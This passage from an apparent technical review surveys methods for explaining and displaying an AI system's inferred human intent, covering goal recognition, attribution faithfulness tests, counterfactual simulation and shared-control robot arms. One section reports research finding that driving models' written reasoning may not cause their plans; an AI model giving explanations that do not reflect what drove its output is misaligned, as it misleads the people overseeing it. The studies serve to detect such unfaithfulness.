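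If we use the weight of each step alone, step 5 in the grid example becomes the strongest evidence for goal 2 over goal 1, and step 8 becomes the weakest. This is a better answer to "why goal 2 and not goal 1?", because at step 5 the agent passed the place where it would have turned if it were heading for goal 1. The full formula, in an appendix to the 2024 paper, gives these weights if the designer uses the probabilities just before each step as the priors.

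But if the user simply asks "why goal 2?", step 8 is the better answer. Goals 2 and 3 were tied until the agent moved up, and this move has the largest weight, 0.17, when we compare goal 2 with both rivals together. XGR also chooses step 8, but only because of the accumulated evidence against goal 1. Designers should therefore use the weight of each step alone and compare the goal with whichever alternatives the user has in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) takes a similar approach to explaining an agent's own actions. When asked "why did you do X and not F?", the agent gives only the reasons relevant to that contrast.

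Alshehri and colleagues compared XGR's answers with those of three graduate students, who marked the most important moves in 15 Sokoban scenarios. XGR's answers fully matched theirs in 11 scenarios for "why" and in 14 for "why not". This agreement is some support for the accumulated scores. But in one scenario where the "why" answers differed, XGR's answer was the eighth and last move, while the students chose the second and seventh. The students also gave the second move as their answer to "why not".

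The students also used one move to answer both questions in the other disagreements. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the students may have confused the questions, and all three later preferred XGR's explanations in these cases. But a move that rules out the rival goals can answer both questions well, as step 5 does in the grid. The students may have preferred XGR's explanations only because two different moves are more informative than the same move twice.

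### Whether the explanations helped people

In a second Sokoban study, 65 people each watched six clips with the system's prediction on screen and then predicted the player's goal. Those who also saw XGR's explanations did better (p = 0.03). They rated the system as more reliable and safer, but their ratings of its predictability and of their confidence in it were not significantly higher. Because participants could see the system's prediction, the explanations may just have made them more willing to accept it when it was right. Alshehri and colleagues instead take the better predictions as a sign of better understanding.

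The largest study used a more realistic task, in which 280 people monitored ships for illegal fishing. In each of eight scenarios, they saw a ship's path on a map and rated how likely the ship was to be going to each of three ports and whether the Coast Guard should intercept it. A ship might enter a prohibited area, avoid a surveillance area or turn off its signal, although bad weather could also interrupt the signal.

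One group worked without assistance and another saw the system's predictions. A third group also saw the evidence for each prediction, and a fourth saw both the evidence and the counterfactual actions. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better, although one sentence in the paper reverses the scale.

People who saw predictions without an explanation judged the ships' destinations less accurately than people with no assistance (p = 0.002). People who also saw evidence and counterfactuals did much better than those who saw predictions alone (p < 0.001). But they did only marginally better than people with no assistance (p = 0.1), which is too weak a result to show that the whole system was better than none.

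The explanations also changed when people relied on the predictions of destinations:

| Comparison | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone, against no explanation | Higher (p = 0.02) | No significant difference |
| Evidence and counterfactuals, against no explanation | No significant difference | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Evidence and counterfactuals, against evidence alone | Lower (p = 0.03) | Lower (p < 0.001) |

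Showing people only the evidence for a prediction made them more likely to accept it when it was wrong, possibly because a list of evidence mainly makes a prediction more persuasive, while a counterfactual gives people something to check. If the explanation is that a ship bound for another port would have turned north by now, the user can check the map to see whether that is true.

None of the explanations improved decisions about sending the Coast Guard (p = 0.98). Alshehri and colleagues suspect the task was too demanding, because people had to combine several signs of illegal activity. Yet the group that saw counterfactuals trusted the system more on all four measures, so measuring trust alone would have missed the lack of improvement. Satisfaction ratings would have been misleading too, because they did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, even though evidence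 alone led to more over-reliance.

Both groups that saw explanations also took longer than the other two (p < 0.001). Slower decisions about destinations tended to be slightly more accurate, so explanations may help partly by making people slow down. But people took about as long with evidence alone as with evidence and counterfactuals, so time does not explain why counterfactuals improved reliance. Someone monitoring ships may be able to take the extra time, but a safety driver who has a second to brake cannot.

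Explaining only surprising predictions is one way to save time. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a kitchen robot's own actions. The odds that someone wanted an explanation rose 3.3-fold with each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale. People rated explanations that gave the key circumstances behind an action 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, and those that gave only the robot's overall goal 1.59. Because people were rating written scenarios, the results are better evidence of what they like than of what helps them decide.

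### Finding the inputs that mattered

XGR needs only the probabilities of the goals after each observation, so designers could also use it with a neural network that updates its prediction after every video frame. XGR would identify the frame that changed the prediction, but not whether the change came from the pedestrian's head, the traffic light or the car's speed.

Feature attribution tries to answer this by scoring each input's contribution. It can reveal that a model does not use the information its designers think it does. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) used a version of Shapley values to study networks that forecast paths. On popular datasets, the networks did not rely on interactions between people, contrary to their designers' claims. They did use interactions on SportVU, a sports dataset where interactions matter more.

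A simpler method shuffles the values of one input between scenes and measures how much worse the predictions become. Random shuffling can produce scenes that make no sense, such as a parked car with a high speed. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024) therefore divided the PIE dataset into 16 types of situation to make the shuffling more targeted. Across five networks, the car's speed and the box around the pedestrian were especially important, and speed appeared to bias some predictions. These results help an engineer judge a network, but they describe its behaviour over many scenes and cannot explain why it predicts that a particular pedestrian will cross.

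Shapley values can explain individual predictions, but Jost and colleagues mostly applied them to forecast accuracy, which can be calculated only after a drive, once the outcome is known. Explaining a live prediction requires measuring the change in the prediction itself. Exact values also take a lot of computation because 20 road users can form more than a million combinations, so Jost and colleagues estimate the values from a random sample.

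### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

The usual way to test an explanation is to remove the inputs it rates as most important and run the model again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, describes two versions of this test. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls when the most important inputs are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those inputs are kept. Suppose a network gives a pedestrian a 0.80 probability of crossing, and the explanation names head direction and the car's speed as the most important inputs. If the probability drops to 0.35 without those two inputs and is still 0.75 with only those two, the explanation passes both tests. If it stays at 0.78 without them, the prediction depended mostly on other inputs.

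Some methods also guarantee that the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. This property is useful, but because it is guaranteed, passing a test for it is little evidence that the methods attribute the prediction to the right inputs.

Removing inputs can mislead. A picture with a grey patch in place of a head is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the head mattered. *Smaller is Better* (2025), which tests explanations of vehicle AI, reduces this problem by filling the gaps with noisy estimates based on the rest of the input. It first removes the inputs that the explanation ranks as most important, and treats a sharper drop in accuracy as a sign of a better explanation.

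*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an attribution is faithful only if it correctly predicts the effect of changing the inputs, and only if training prepared the model for such changes. By this standard, researchers could test explanations more convincingly on a path forecaster trained on scenes with some road users missing, as some of Roelofs and colleagues' networks were.

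Recent results give reasons to be careful even when an explanation passes:

- *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.
- *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes. Three attribution methods were about equally faithful, but they emphasised different kinds of inputs.
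- *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values, on 116 internal features of a language model. Its importance scores were moderately related to how much each feature mattered, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two tests. But they gave no reliable indication of whether a feature made the output more or less likely.

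The last problem would be serious in an explanation of intent, because SHAP might correctly identify a pedestrian's turned head as important but wrongly show it as making crossing less likely. The experiment used a language model, so designers would need to repeat it on their own network before relying on the direction SHAP gives for an effect.

### Attention maps

Many networks, including Rahman and colleagues' crossing predictor, calculate attention weights, which determine how much each piece of information contributes when the network combines several. Displaying these weights as an explanation, for example by highlighting the pedestrian's legs on the screen, is tempting because the network already calculates them and uses them to make its prediction.

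An attention map may not accurately show what a prediction depends on. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers altered a network's attention so that it focused on entirely different words, with almost no change in the output. If the same were true of a model that predicts whether a pedestrian will cross, the same prediction could come with a map highlighting the pedestrian's legs or one highlighting a parked car. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that such experiments do not completely rule out attention as an explanation. Most of these studies used networks that classify text.

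Researchers can test attention by setting the largest weights to zero, rescaling the rest and measuring how the output changes. *CVTA* (2026) did this for a network that forecasts medical measurements. Ignoring the three variables with the most attention increased the average squared error by 0.0417, with a very narrow margin of uncertainty, so these variables did affect the forecasts. Showing that the weights also rank variables correctly requires a smaller increase when the network ignores three variables with little attention. Attention can be informative in one network and misleading in another, so designers have to test it in their own.

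### Changing the evidence

A counterfactual input is a changed version of the evidence that leads to a different prediction. It differs from XGR's counterfactual action, which is what the person would have done if they had wanted something else. For a pedestrian, the explanation might be "the system would have predicted waiting if she had been looking at her phone". An engineer can test this by editing the video and running the network again, provided the edit changes nothing else that matters.

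*TraCE* (2026) explains predictions about videos using named patterns of motion, and tests these explanations by playing clips backwards or rotating them. In the published examples, the active patterns changed with the direction of motion, as they should. The researchers also switched off patterns inside the network. In one case, this corrected a wrong prediction by removing a pattern that did not match the real motion. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a sensible-looking label, because it shows that the pattern affected the prediction.

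The same test could work for a crossing predictor. If the explanation is that someone is approaching the kerb, reversing the clip should remove that reason and lower the predicted probability of crossing. But the reversed clip shows someone walking backwards, and a network might also react to how unusual that is. Filming the same person walking away would be a fairer comparison.

### Causes in traffic

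Changing one road user's behaviour also changes how the others respond, so researchers simulate what would have happened if one of them had acted differently, rather than just editing a recording. Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, did this for 3,396 scenes from real driving to find out which drivers had influenced which.

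*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system that uses simulations to answer passengers' questions about the decisions of a car that uses IGP2. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, CEMA goes back to a moment before the decision and simulates 100 possible continuations. In each one, it samples the other vehicles' goals according to the probabilities IGP2 assigned to them. The car changes lanes in some of these simulations and stays in its lane in others.

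CEMA then looks for two kinds of reason. It compares the average outcomes with and without the lane change to find what the car gained. If the trip took 20 seconds with the lane change and 26 without, saving time would be one reason. It also fits a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts whether the lane change happens from facts such as "vehicle 1 is slowing down", to find what other vehicles contributed. CEMA uses the facts with the largest coefficients as the explanation. In one example, CEMA answered that changing lanes would save time, that vehicle 1 would be slower than the car, and that vehicle 1 would slow down and turn right.

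There is good reason to think CEMA's explanations are faithful, because its simulations use the car's own planner. Gyevnar and colleagues found that its answers matched explanations by IGP2's designers in four scenarios. CEMA still found the main causes when they increased the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, most of them irrelevant. But the regression measures which facts occur together with the lane change. If vehicle 1 nearly always slows down when it is about to turn, the regression cannot cleanly separate the effects of slowing and turning.

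CEMA's answers also leave out uncertainty about intent. "It will decelerate and turn right" is IGP2's inference about another driver, but the passenger hears it as a fact. The importance of each cause hardly changed when Gyevnar and colleagues made the predictions about other vehicles much less certain. They present this as robustness, and it is useful for finding causes. But the explanation may therefore sound the same whether the system assigns a high or low probability to the other driver's goal.

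In a study with 200 people, participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as some of the best explanations written by other people. Their trust in self-driving cars was also slightly higher after they read the explanations. The study did not test whether they could predict the car's behaviour better or tell when it was wrong.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses which simulations to run. It can remove a vehicle, add one, or make one behave differently. The model revises its explanation after each simulation, for up to ten rounds. For instance, it might remove vehicle 1, find that the car no longer changes lanes, and conclude that vehicle 1 caused the lane change.

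Researchers tested AXIS with five language models in ten driving scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations and used them to choose the car's goal and next action, each from four options.

| Information given to the evaluator | Correct goal | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56% | 53% |
| Explanation without simulations | 45% to 59% | 27% to 59% |
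| Explanation from AXIS | 50% to 73% | 45% to 73% |

The explanations without simulations were of little use, and some made the evaluator less accurate than no explanation did. AXIS improved goal prediction for four of the five models, but most of these figures have a standard error of about ten percentage points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. Its explanations also scored higher for correctness with every model. However, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the best-scoring explanation from all of AXIS's rounds, which gave it an advantage over models that explained the scene only once.

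The evaluator is also a poor substitute for a passenger. It often gave explanations lower scores for leaving out exact times and distances, but Gyevnár and colleagues note that people may not want those details. They plan to repeat the evaluation with people.

### Reasons written by language models

A vision-language model can write an explanation along with its prediction, such as "she has turned toward the road, so she will probably cross". This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and it could mention cues that nobody listed in advance. But a model can learn to write plausible reasons that it did not use to make the prediction.

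*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path base the plan on that reasoning. The researchers built a training set in which the written reasoning matched the plan, then trained models with different parts of the input missing. The plans became much worse without information about the car's own state and route, but hardly changed without the written reasoning. The researchers conclude that the reasoning may be a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan.

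This result is about what the car itself will do, but a model that predicts a pedestrian's intent could have the same problem. Its explanation might mention the pedestrian's gaze when its prediction relied on the car's speed.

Removing the reasoning is an incomplete test because a model could work out the same thing again from the video. A more direct test is to change the text, for example by replacing "she has turned toward the road" with "she has turned away from the road", and let the model continue. If it gives the same probability of crossing, that sentence probably did not drive the prediction. If the probability changes, the sentence can influence the prediction, although the model may still have been wrong about where she was looking.

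Researchers can also test individual steps in a chain of reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) ranks the earlier steps by their apparent influence on a later one, removes the top-ranked steps and measures how much less probable the later step becomes. A large drop means that the model was using the removed steps. For an intent predictor, this could separate the steps that led to the prediction "she will cross" from those that merely came before it.

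## Showing people the goal the robot has inferred

A wheelchair user who sees the word "tissues" on a screen knows immediately whether the robot has guessed right, so the inferred goal is often all the explanation they need. A designer can also convey the goal with a picture, a sound, a vibration or the robot arm's movement, or have the robot ask.

### How a wrong guess becomes a tug

In shared control, the arm's movement blends the robot's command, weighted by α, with the user's, weighted by 1 − α. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, reviewed 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and counted 32 that blend inputs. Some systems keep α constant. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* used 0.4, so the user could always overrule the robot by pushing equally hard. Other systems increase α as the robot gets closer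 to the inferred goal or as that goal becomes more likely relative to the other candidates. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) describes both rules.

Liu and colleagues combine confidence and nearness to the goal, setting α = 0.4 + 0.4 × c × n in their experiments. The confidence factor c rises from 0 at a probability of 0.6 to 1 at certainty. The nearness factor n rises from 0 when the distance to the goal is 80% of the size of the workspace to 1 when it is 10%.

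Suppose the user wants the cup on the right, but the robot has inferred that they want the tissues on the left. The user and the robot command the arm to move sideways in opposite directions, each at 5 cm per second, the top speed of Liu and colleagues' real arm.

| Probability of the tissues | Distance to the tissues, as a share of the workspace | α | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Any | 0.40 | 1.0 cm/s toward the cup |
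| 0.9 | 45% | 0.55 | 0.5 cm/s toward the tissues |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.70 | 2.0 cm/s toward the tissues |
| 1.0 | 10% | 0.80 | 3.0 cm/s toward the tissues |

In the last three rows, the user pushes the joystick as far as it will go and the arm still moves away from the cup. Even in the first row, the arm moves toward the cup at only a fifth of its normal speed. If the user releases the stick, this controller gives the robot full control, and the arm moves toward the tissues at 5 cm per second.

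The tug usually weakens as the user pushes toward the cup, but by then the user has already made the effort to resist it. Each push is evidence that the user wants the cup, which lowers the probability of the tissues and then α. In *Communicating Inferred Goals*, the belief update uses only the user's commands, so the robot does not treat its own steering as evidence. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes users who "fight" the assistance, and notes that it is hard to find a rule that is neither too timid nor too aggressive.

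A high probability is also a poor reason for the robot to take control when the user's goal is missing from its list. When the hand moved toward the unlisted spoon in the earlier example, the bottle's probability rose above 0.99, which would bring α close to its maximum. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) avoids this by basing α on how well the best goal explains the user's input, measured by an estimate of beta. The bottle explains the movement badly, so the user keeps control.

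Designers can also make α respond to disagreement. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), people correct a robot while it learns a task. They gain control when their command differs from the robot's, when they push hard, or when the robot is uncertain. The software shifts control gradually to give them time to react. According to an analysis in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), a robot should help less when it is unsure of the goal, but more when the surroundings leave little room for error.

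These rules limit how strongly the robot can act on a wrong guess, but they don't show the guess to the user. According to Kenny and colleagues, designers often build the estimate of intent into the assistance, so there may be no separate estimate to display until someone redesigns the software.

### The same robot with four displays

Belsare and colleagues kept the inference and the blending the same and changed only what users saw or heard. Twenty-five people used a game controller to steer a robot arm. In two versions, a tablet showed either a box around the most likely object or boxes and confidence scores for all the objects. In two others, a voice in the user's headphones either named the most likely object whenever it changed or gave the confidence score for every object that scored above 40%. Participants also used the arm with the inference hidden and with no assistance.

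They did two tasks. In one, they put drinks on the top level of a shelf and mustard bottles on the lower level. In the other, they picked three of the six items in a cluttered workspace and put them into recycling bins in a fixed order.

In both tasks, all four displays increased the share of time the robot's top goal matched the person's real one. They also reduced how often the robot switched its top goal. The displays did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, but with 25 people, small differences could have gone undetected.

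Trust followed a different pattern. Only the single box in the sorting task raised it significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. In the shelving task, the same display was associated with a rise from 4.40 to 5.28, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants' favourite versions also depended on the task:

| Version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
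| Likeliest object on screen | 24% | 48% |
| All objects and scores on screen | 52% | 16% |
| Likeliest object spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Confidence scores spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Assistance with no display | 8% | 4% |
| No assistance | 4% | 8% |

One participant liked the confidence numbers while shelving but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." With more objects, users have more boxes to read while steering also needs more of their attention. Speech adds another problem because users can choose when to look at a screen but not when to hear a voice. Another participant found the spoken scores so distracting that they could not concentrate. A few people preferred hearing a single name because they could keep their eyes on the arm.

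The inference software was identical in every version with assistance, so the improvement in agreement must have come from how people moved the joystick. Someone who sees the box jump to the wrong bottle can steer more sharply toward the right one, and someone who sees it on the right bottle can hold steady and avoid small movements that make the goal harder to infer. Showing the guess therefore improves the evidence for the next one. This also means that a designer cannot learn how accurate the inference will be with a display by running it on recordings of people who didn't have one.

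Agreement can also increase when users give in to the robot, but this is unlikely to explain the sorting results, because participants in that task had to collect particular items in order.

Belsare and colleagues also measure corrective input indirectly, by counting switches. If the robot stayed wrong for a whole reach while the user pulled against it, there would be no switches to count. The experiment shows that a display helps people and the robot settle on the same goal, but it does not separately measure how quickly people catch a mistake the robot is confident about. It also did not include people with motor impairments, whom Belsare and colleagues propose to study next.

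### Showing the route as well

An earlier experiment suggests that showing the goal is not always enough. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) had 27 people steer a robot to grasp four objects while wearing augmented-reality headsets, which overlay graphics on the wearer's view of the room. One group saw no graphics showing the robot's guess, another saw a sphere around the inferred object, and a third saw the sphere and a series of virtual grippers along the planned route.

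Brooks and Szafir measured the share of each successful grasp that people spent without touching the controls. It averaged 33% with no graphics, 39% with the sphere, and 58% with both the sphere and the route. Only the display with both was significantly better than no graphics (p = 0.01). It was also the only one that made the movement seem more predictable, raising the rating from 2.2 to 3.2 out of 5. Neither display significantly improved usability ratings.

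The two studies measured different things, so their results can both be right. Users may be able to correct the robot's guess knowing only the inferred goal, but to let go they also need some confidence in how the arm will get there. An arm sometimes has to move away from an object before reaching for it because a joint has reached its limit. A user who sees only a sphere around the cup could mistake this for a change of goal or a fault, whereas the ghostly grippers show that it is part of the route. The groups averaged only nine people, though, so the sphere alone may have had a benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

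Letting go is also desirable only when the robot has inferred the right object. Brooks and Szafir did not report separately how people behaved when the robot inferred the wrong one, so the rise to 58% could include some over-reliance.

*Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which sixteen people handed a cube to a robot arm. In half of the conditions, the software deliberately shifted the robot's estimate of the cube's position by about 10 cm and tilted it. A headset showed an outline of the cube where the robot had located it, and a virtual gripper where the real one would close. People needed to move the cube to meet the gripper.

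| Failed handovers, for 48 successful ones | No graphics | Graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Normal estimate | 4 | 4 |
| Shifted estimate | 10 | 4 |

With the graphics, people tended to move the cube to the correct place early and hold it there, whereas without them they kept adjusting as the arm approached. The counts are small, and everyone did the shifted conditions last, after some practice. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a display is most useful when the robot is wrong and the person can do something about it.

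The robot's error was in locating an object, which is simpler to fix than a wrong goal. A person can move a cube 10 cm to match the robot's estimate, but a wheelchair user should not have to accept the tissues because the robot wrongly inferred that they wanted them. Newbury and colleagues found that the graphics raised trust from 3.1 to 3.9 out of 5, averaged over accurate and inaccurate estimates. A similar rise in trust could do harm in a task where people could not compensate for the error.

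### Using the arm's movement

A screen or headset takes attention away from the arm. The alternative is legible motion, in which the arm moves so that its path makes the inferred goal obvious. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* distinguishes this from predictable motion:

- Predictable motion maximises P(movement | goal). It is what someone who already knows the goal would expect.
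- Legible motion maximises P(goal | movement). It lets someone who doesn't know the goal work it out.

The two are the same when a direct path to one goal would make no sense for any other goal. They differ when the cup and the tissues are close together, because the direct paths to them are then nearly identical.

Liu and colleagues measure how well a robot's action a reveals the inferred goal g* by comparing it with the rival that the user could most easily confuse with it:

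L(a) = log π(a | g*) − log max π(a | g), over all g other than g*

Here π(a | g) is the probability that a user who wanted g would take action a, according to the same Boltzmann model the robot uses to infer the user's goal. L(a) is the weight of evidence again, but applied to the robot's movement instead of the user's. If L(a) is 0, the action fits a rival goal equally well. The robot chooses the action with the highest value of λ × L(a) minus the remaining distance to the goal, so λ sets how much efficiency it will give up for clarity.

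For example, suppose the tissues are 40 cm in front of the gripper and 4 cm to the left, the cup is 40 cm in front and 4 cm to the right, and the robot has inferred that the goal is the tissues. For a step from this starting point, L is β times the difference between the step's progress toward the tissues and its progress toward the cup. In the table, β is 1 per centimetre.

| 5 cm step | Progress toward the tissues | Progress toward the cup | L |
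|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the tissues | 5.0 cm | 4.9 cm | 0.11 |
| 30 degrees to the left | 4.5 cm | 3.9 cm | 0.56 |

The angled step makes half a centimetre less progress than the direct step but provides about five times as much evidence. The robot chooses the angled step if λ is above roughly 1.1.

Liu and colleagues first tested this in a simulation in which 20 people steered a dot toward one of two neighbouring targets. Halfway there, the simulation paused and participants said which target they thought the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they were right in 54% of trials, close to chance. With λ at 5, they were right in 96%. Raising λ to 10 increased this only to 99%, and some participants found the robot too assertive. Average ratings of collaboration were about the same at both settings.

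Fifteen people then steered a real arm toward one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion reduced their effort on the joystick by 27% and raised ratings of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10, but it took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The extra second seems worthwhile for someone who finds a joystick tiring, though it would be more of a burden when repeated over a whole meal. The researchers did not pause the real arm to ask participants about its goal, so the evidence that people could identify the goal comes only from the simulation.

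These experiments mainly tested whether people recognise a correct guess. In the simulation with λ at 5, participants said that the robot had understood them in 96% of trials. Liu and colleagues did not evaluate confident wrong inferences, and they warn that legible motion could make these harder to resist. In the example, if the user wants the cup, the direct step moves the gripper only 0.5 cm to the left, while the angled step moves it 2.5 cm, so the user will notice the mistake sooner but have more to undo. High confidence also gives the robot a larger share of control. A designer could let the arm start in a clear direction but keep α low until the user has had time to object.

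Geometry also limits what a robot's motion can show. If the cup is directly behind the tissues, any movement toward one is a movement toward the other. Liu and colleagues tested only two targets, but with ten objects on the table, a path that rules out one neighbour may point at another.

The hallway experiments in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction* offer some evidence that motion can convey a robot's intent even to distracted people. Forty-five people walked past a robot while listening to a passage and answering questions about it. When the robot exaggerated the side it would pass on, the robot and the pedestrian were on course for a comfortable gap 2.35 seconds before their closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds without legible motion. People's ratings of the robots did not differ significantly, so a questionnaire alone would have missed this benefit. However, the robot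 was showing its own plan, so pedestrians did not have to judge whether it had inferred their goals correctly.

### Getting the attention of someone who is looking away

A user may want to look away while the arm works, which makes both a screen and legible motion less useful. *Communicating Inferred Goals* combined a headset with a wristband that could squeeze and vibrate. The headset showed a path to every likely goal, with paths to more probable goals in brighter orange. The wristband was used when the robot needed help.

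To find those moments, the software calculates how much worse the robot's next step would be than the best step for each goal, averaged over the belief:

C = Σ b(g) × [value of the best step for g − value of the robot's step for g]

In the user study, the value of a step was minus the squared distance to the goal after that step. While its belief is split between goals, the robot heads for their average position, weighted by probability. Suppose it is carrying a cup in 5 cm steps toward two equally likely shelves, one 20 cm above the cup and the other 20 cm below. When the shelves are 100 cm away, C is about 20, because heading between them is nearly as good as heading for either. When they are 10 cm away, C is about 124, because the robot now has to choose between them, even though its belief is the same. If C exceeds a threshold set by the designer, the wristband squeezes.

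The software then picks the vibration pattern that should draw the most informative response about the user's goal. For the two shelves, the top and bottom of the band vibrate in turn to prompt the user to push the joystick up or down. A left–right pattern would not help, because a push in either direction would be consistent with both shelves.

Ten people used this system while playing a game on a screen placed where they could not watch both it and the robot at once. They scored higher in the game with the wristband than without it. Compared with an ordinary display on the game screen, the headset alone did not significantly reduce the time they spent steering. With both the headset and the wristband, people spent the least time steering, and the robot ended with the most confidence in the right goal per second of steering. The last two results overlap, because dividing the robot's confidence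 by a shorter steering time gives a higher number.

Some participants disliked wearing the headset, and the researchers suggest that an ordinary screen with a wristband might work just as well. A wristband could also send simpler signals. In *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026) divide a robot's states into confirmations and exceptions and give them abstract touch patterns. An assistive arm could use one pulse to signal that it has settled on a goal and another to signal that it has lost confidence in that goal.

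If the robot speaks, it should start with the information that best distinguishes the inferred goal from the alternatives. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) had ten people read a warehouse robot's plan one step at a time and guess its goal. When the most revealing steps came first, such as "I will grab a red circle", people guessed correctly 85% of the time after reading a fifth of the plan. When the steps followed the order in which the robot would perform them, people needed almost the whole plan to do as well. The study tested the robot's own plan, but the same principle suggests that a robot describing a goal it has inferred should say "getting the tissues" rather than "moving forward and left".

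### When to ask

If the robot's belief is evenly split between goals, displaying only the top goal hides the robot's uncertainty, and legible motion commits the arm to a goal that is barely more likely than the others. Asking the person can resolve the uncertainty, but it interrupts them. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) warns that redundant questions erode trust, and that watching the person a little longer may provide the answer without an interruption.

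Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, present BALI, a system that helps someone cook without having a fixed list of dishes. Its language model proposes possible goals and scores them. BALI measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the belief, H = −Σ b(g) log b(g), and asks a question when

H > C(t) × log n

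where n is the number of goals and C(t) is the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum.

After the first push of the joystick, the probabilities are 0.45 for the tissues, 0.40 for the cup and 0.15 for the bottle, so H is 92% of its maximum, log 3. Suppose C starts at 1 after a question and falls to 0.5 over a minute. If the belief stayed this uncertain, the robot could ask again after about ten seconds. If the probabilities were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, H would be 36% of its maximum and the robot would not ask at all.

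This rule doesn't account for whether the robot needs the answer yet. If every likely dish starts with boiling water, the robot can start boiling it and learn more from what the person does next. The score C used for the wristband does account for this, so a designer could require both high entropy and a choice the robot can no longer delay.

BALI selects the question that should reduce entropy most. In the joystick example, if answers are reliable, "Do you want the tissues?" would reduce it by 0.69 on average, and "Do you want the bottle?" by 0.42, because the answer is probably no. But BALI treats all answers as equally likely to simplify the calculation, which would raise the bottle question's score to 0.66. This could make the robot ask about unlikely options too often. When only a few goals are left, the robot can avoid this problem by naming them all. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026)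 prompts a language model to write one short question listing the available options, such as "Would you like the tissues, the cup or the bottle?"

In 967 simulated cooking sessions, BALI's top guess was right 57.5% of the time without questions and 75% to 79% with them, depending on the language model. It asked about two questions per session, while the recipes took 23 steps on average. With questions, the number of unnecessary steps fell from 4.9 to between 3.1 and 4.1. However, the simulated cooks made no mistakes and could not get annoyed by the questions. Ghose and colleagues tested the system on a real robot with only three people and left the study of what people think of the questions to future work. The real robot took 12 to 14 seconds to make each decision, which may be tolerable between steps of a recipe but is too slow for an arm that is already moving. A user who cannot speak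 easily also needs another way to reply, such as pushing the joystick in response to a vibration.

### Choosing between a display, motion, a question and silence

These experiments compare only some of the options directly, so the following order of steps for an assistive arm is partly a matter of judgement. The software can repeat the steps each time it updates its belief about the user's goal.

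1. Check whether any goal on the list explains the user's input. If none does, return control to the user and show that the robot has no good guess. Highlighting the least bad candidate would be misleading, and asking the user to choose from the same list would not help.
2. Check whether the likely goals require different movements yet. If they don't, stay silent and help with the part they have in common. A small marker on a screen can remain, since the user is free to ignore it.
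3. If the robot has to choose and no goal clearly leads, slow down and ask one question that names the leading options. Use a vibration first if the user is looking elsewhere, and don't ask again until the user has had time to act on the answer.
4. If one goal leads and the user can easily see a screen, mark that goal. Add the alternatives only if there are few objects, and add the planned route if the arm will make a detour or if the user should be able to let go.
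5. If a screen would be a distraction, use legible motion, as long as the goals lie in different directions and the arm has room to swing wide. Keep α below 0.5 while the user is pushing the other way, so that they can still overrule a wrong guess.

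## Testing an intent model and meeting legal duties

Designers should test an intent model before they test its explanations, because a clear explanation cannot make a bad prediction useful. Suppose a factory robot hands parts to a worker at an assembly bench. A camera tracks the worker's eyes, and software infers which part the worker wants next. The software also slows the robot's arm when it infers that the worker is about to reach into the arm's path.

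### Accuracy and timing

Testers first need to know how early in a reach the robot can correctly predict which part the worker will pick. They can stop each recorded reach after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the movement and calculate the accuracy at each point. If the robot is right 45% of the time after a fifth of the reach, 70% about halfway and 96% at the end, the last figure matters least, because by then the worker is already holding the part. Testers also need to compare each figure with the accuracy of a simple method, such as always naming the part that workers pick most often.

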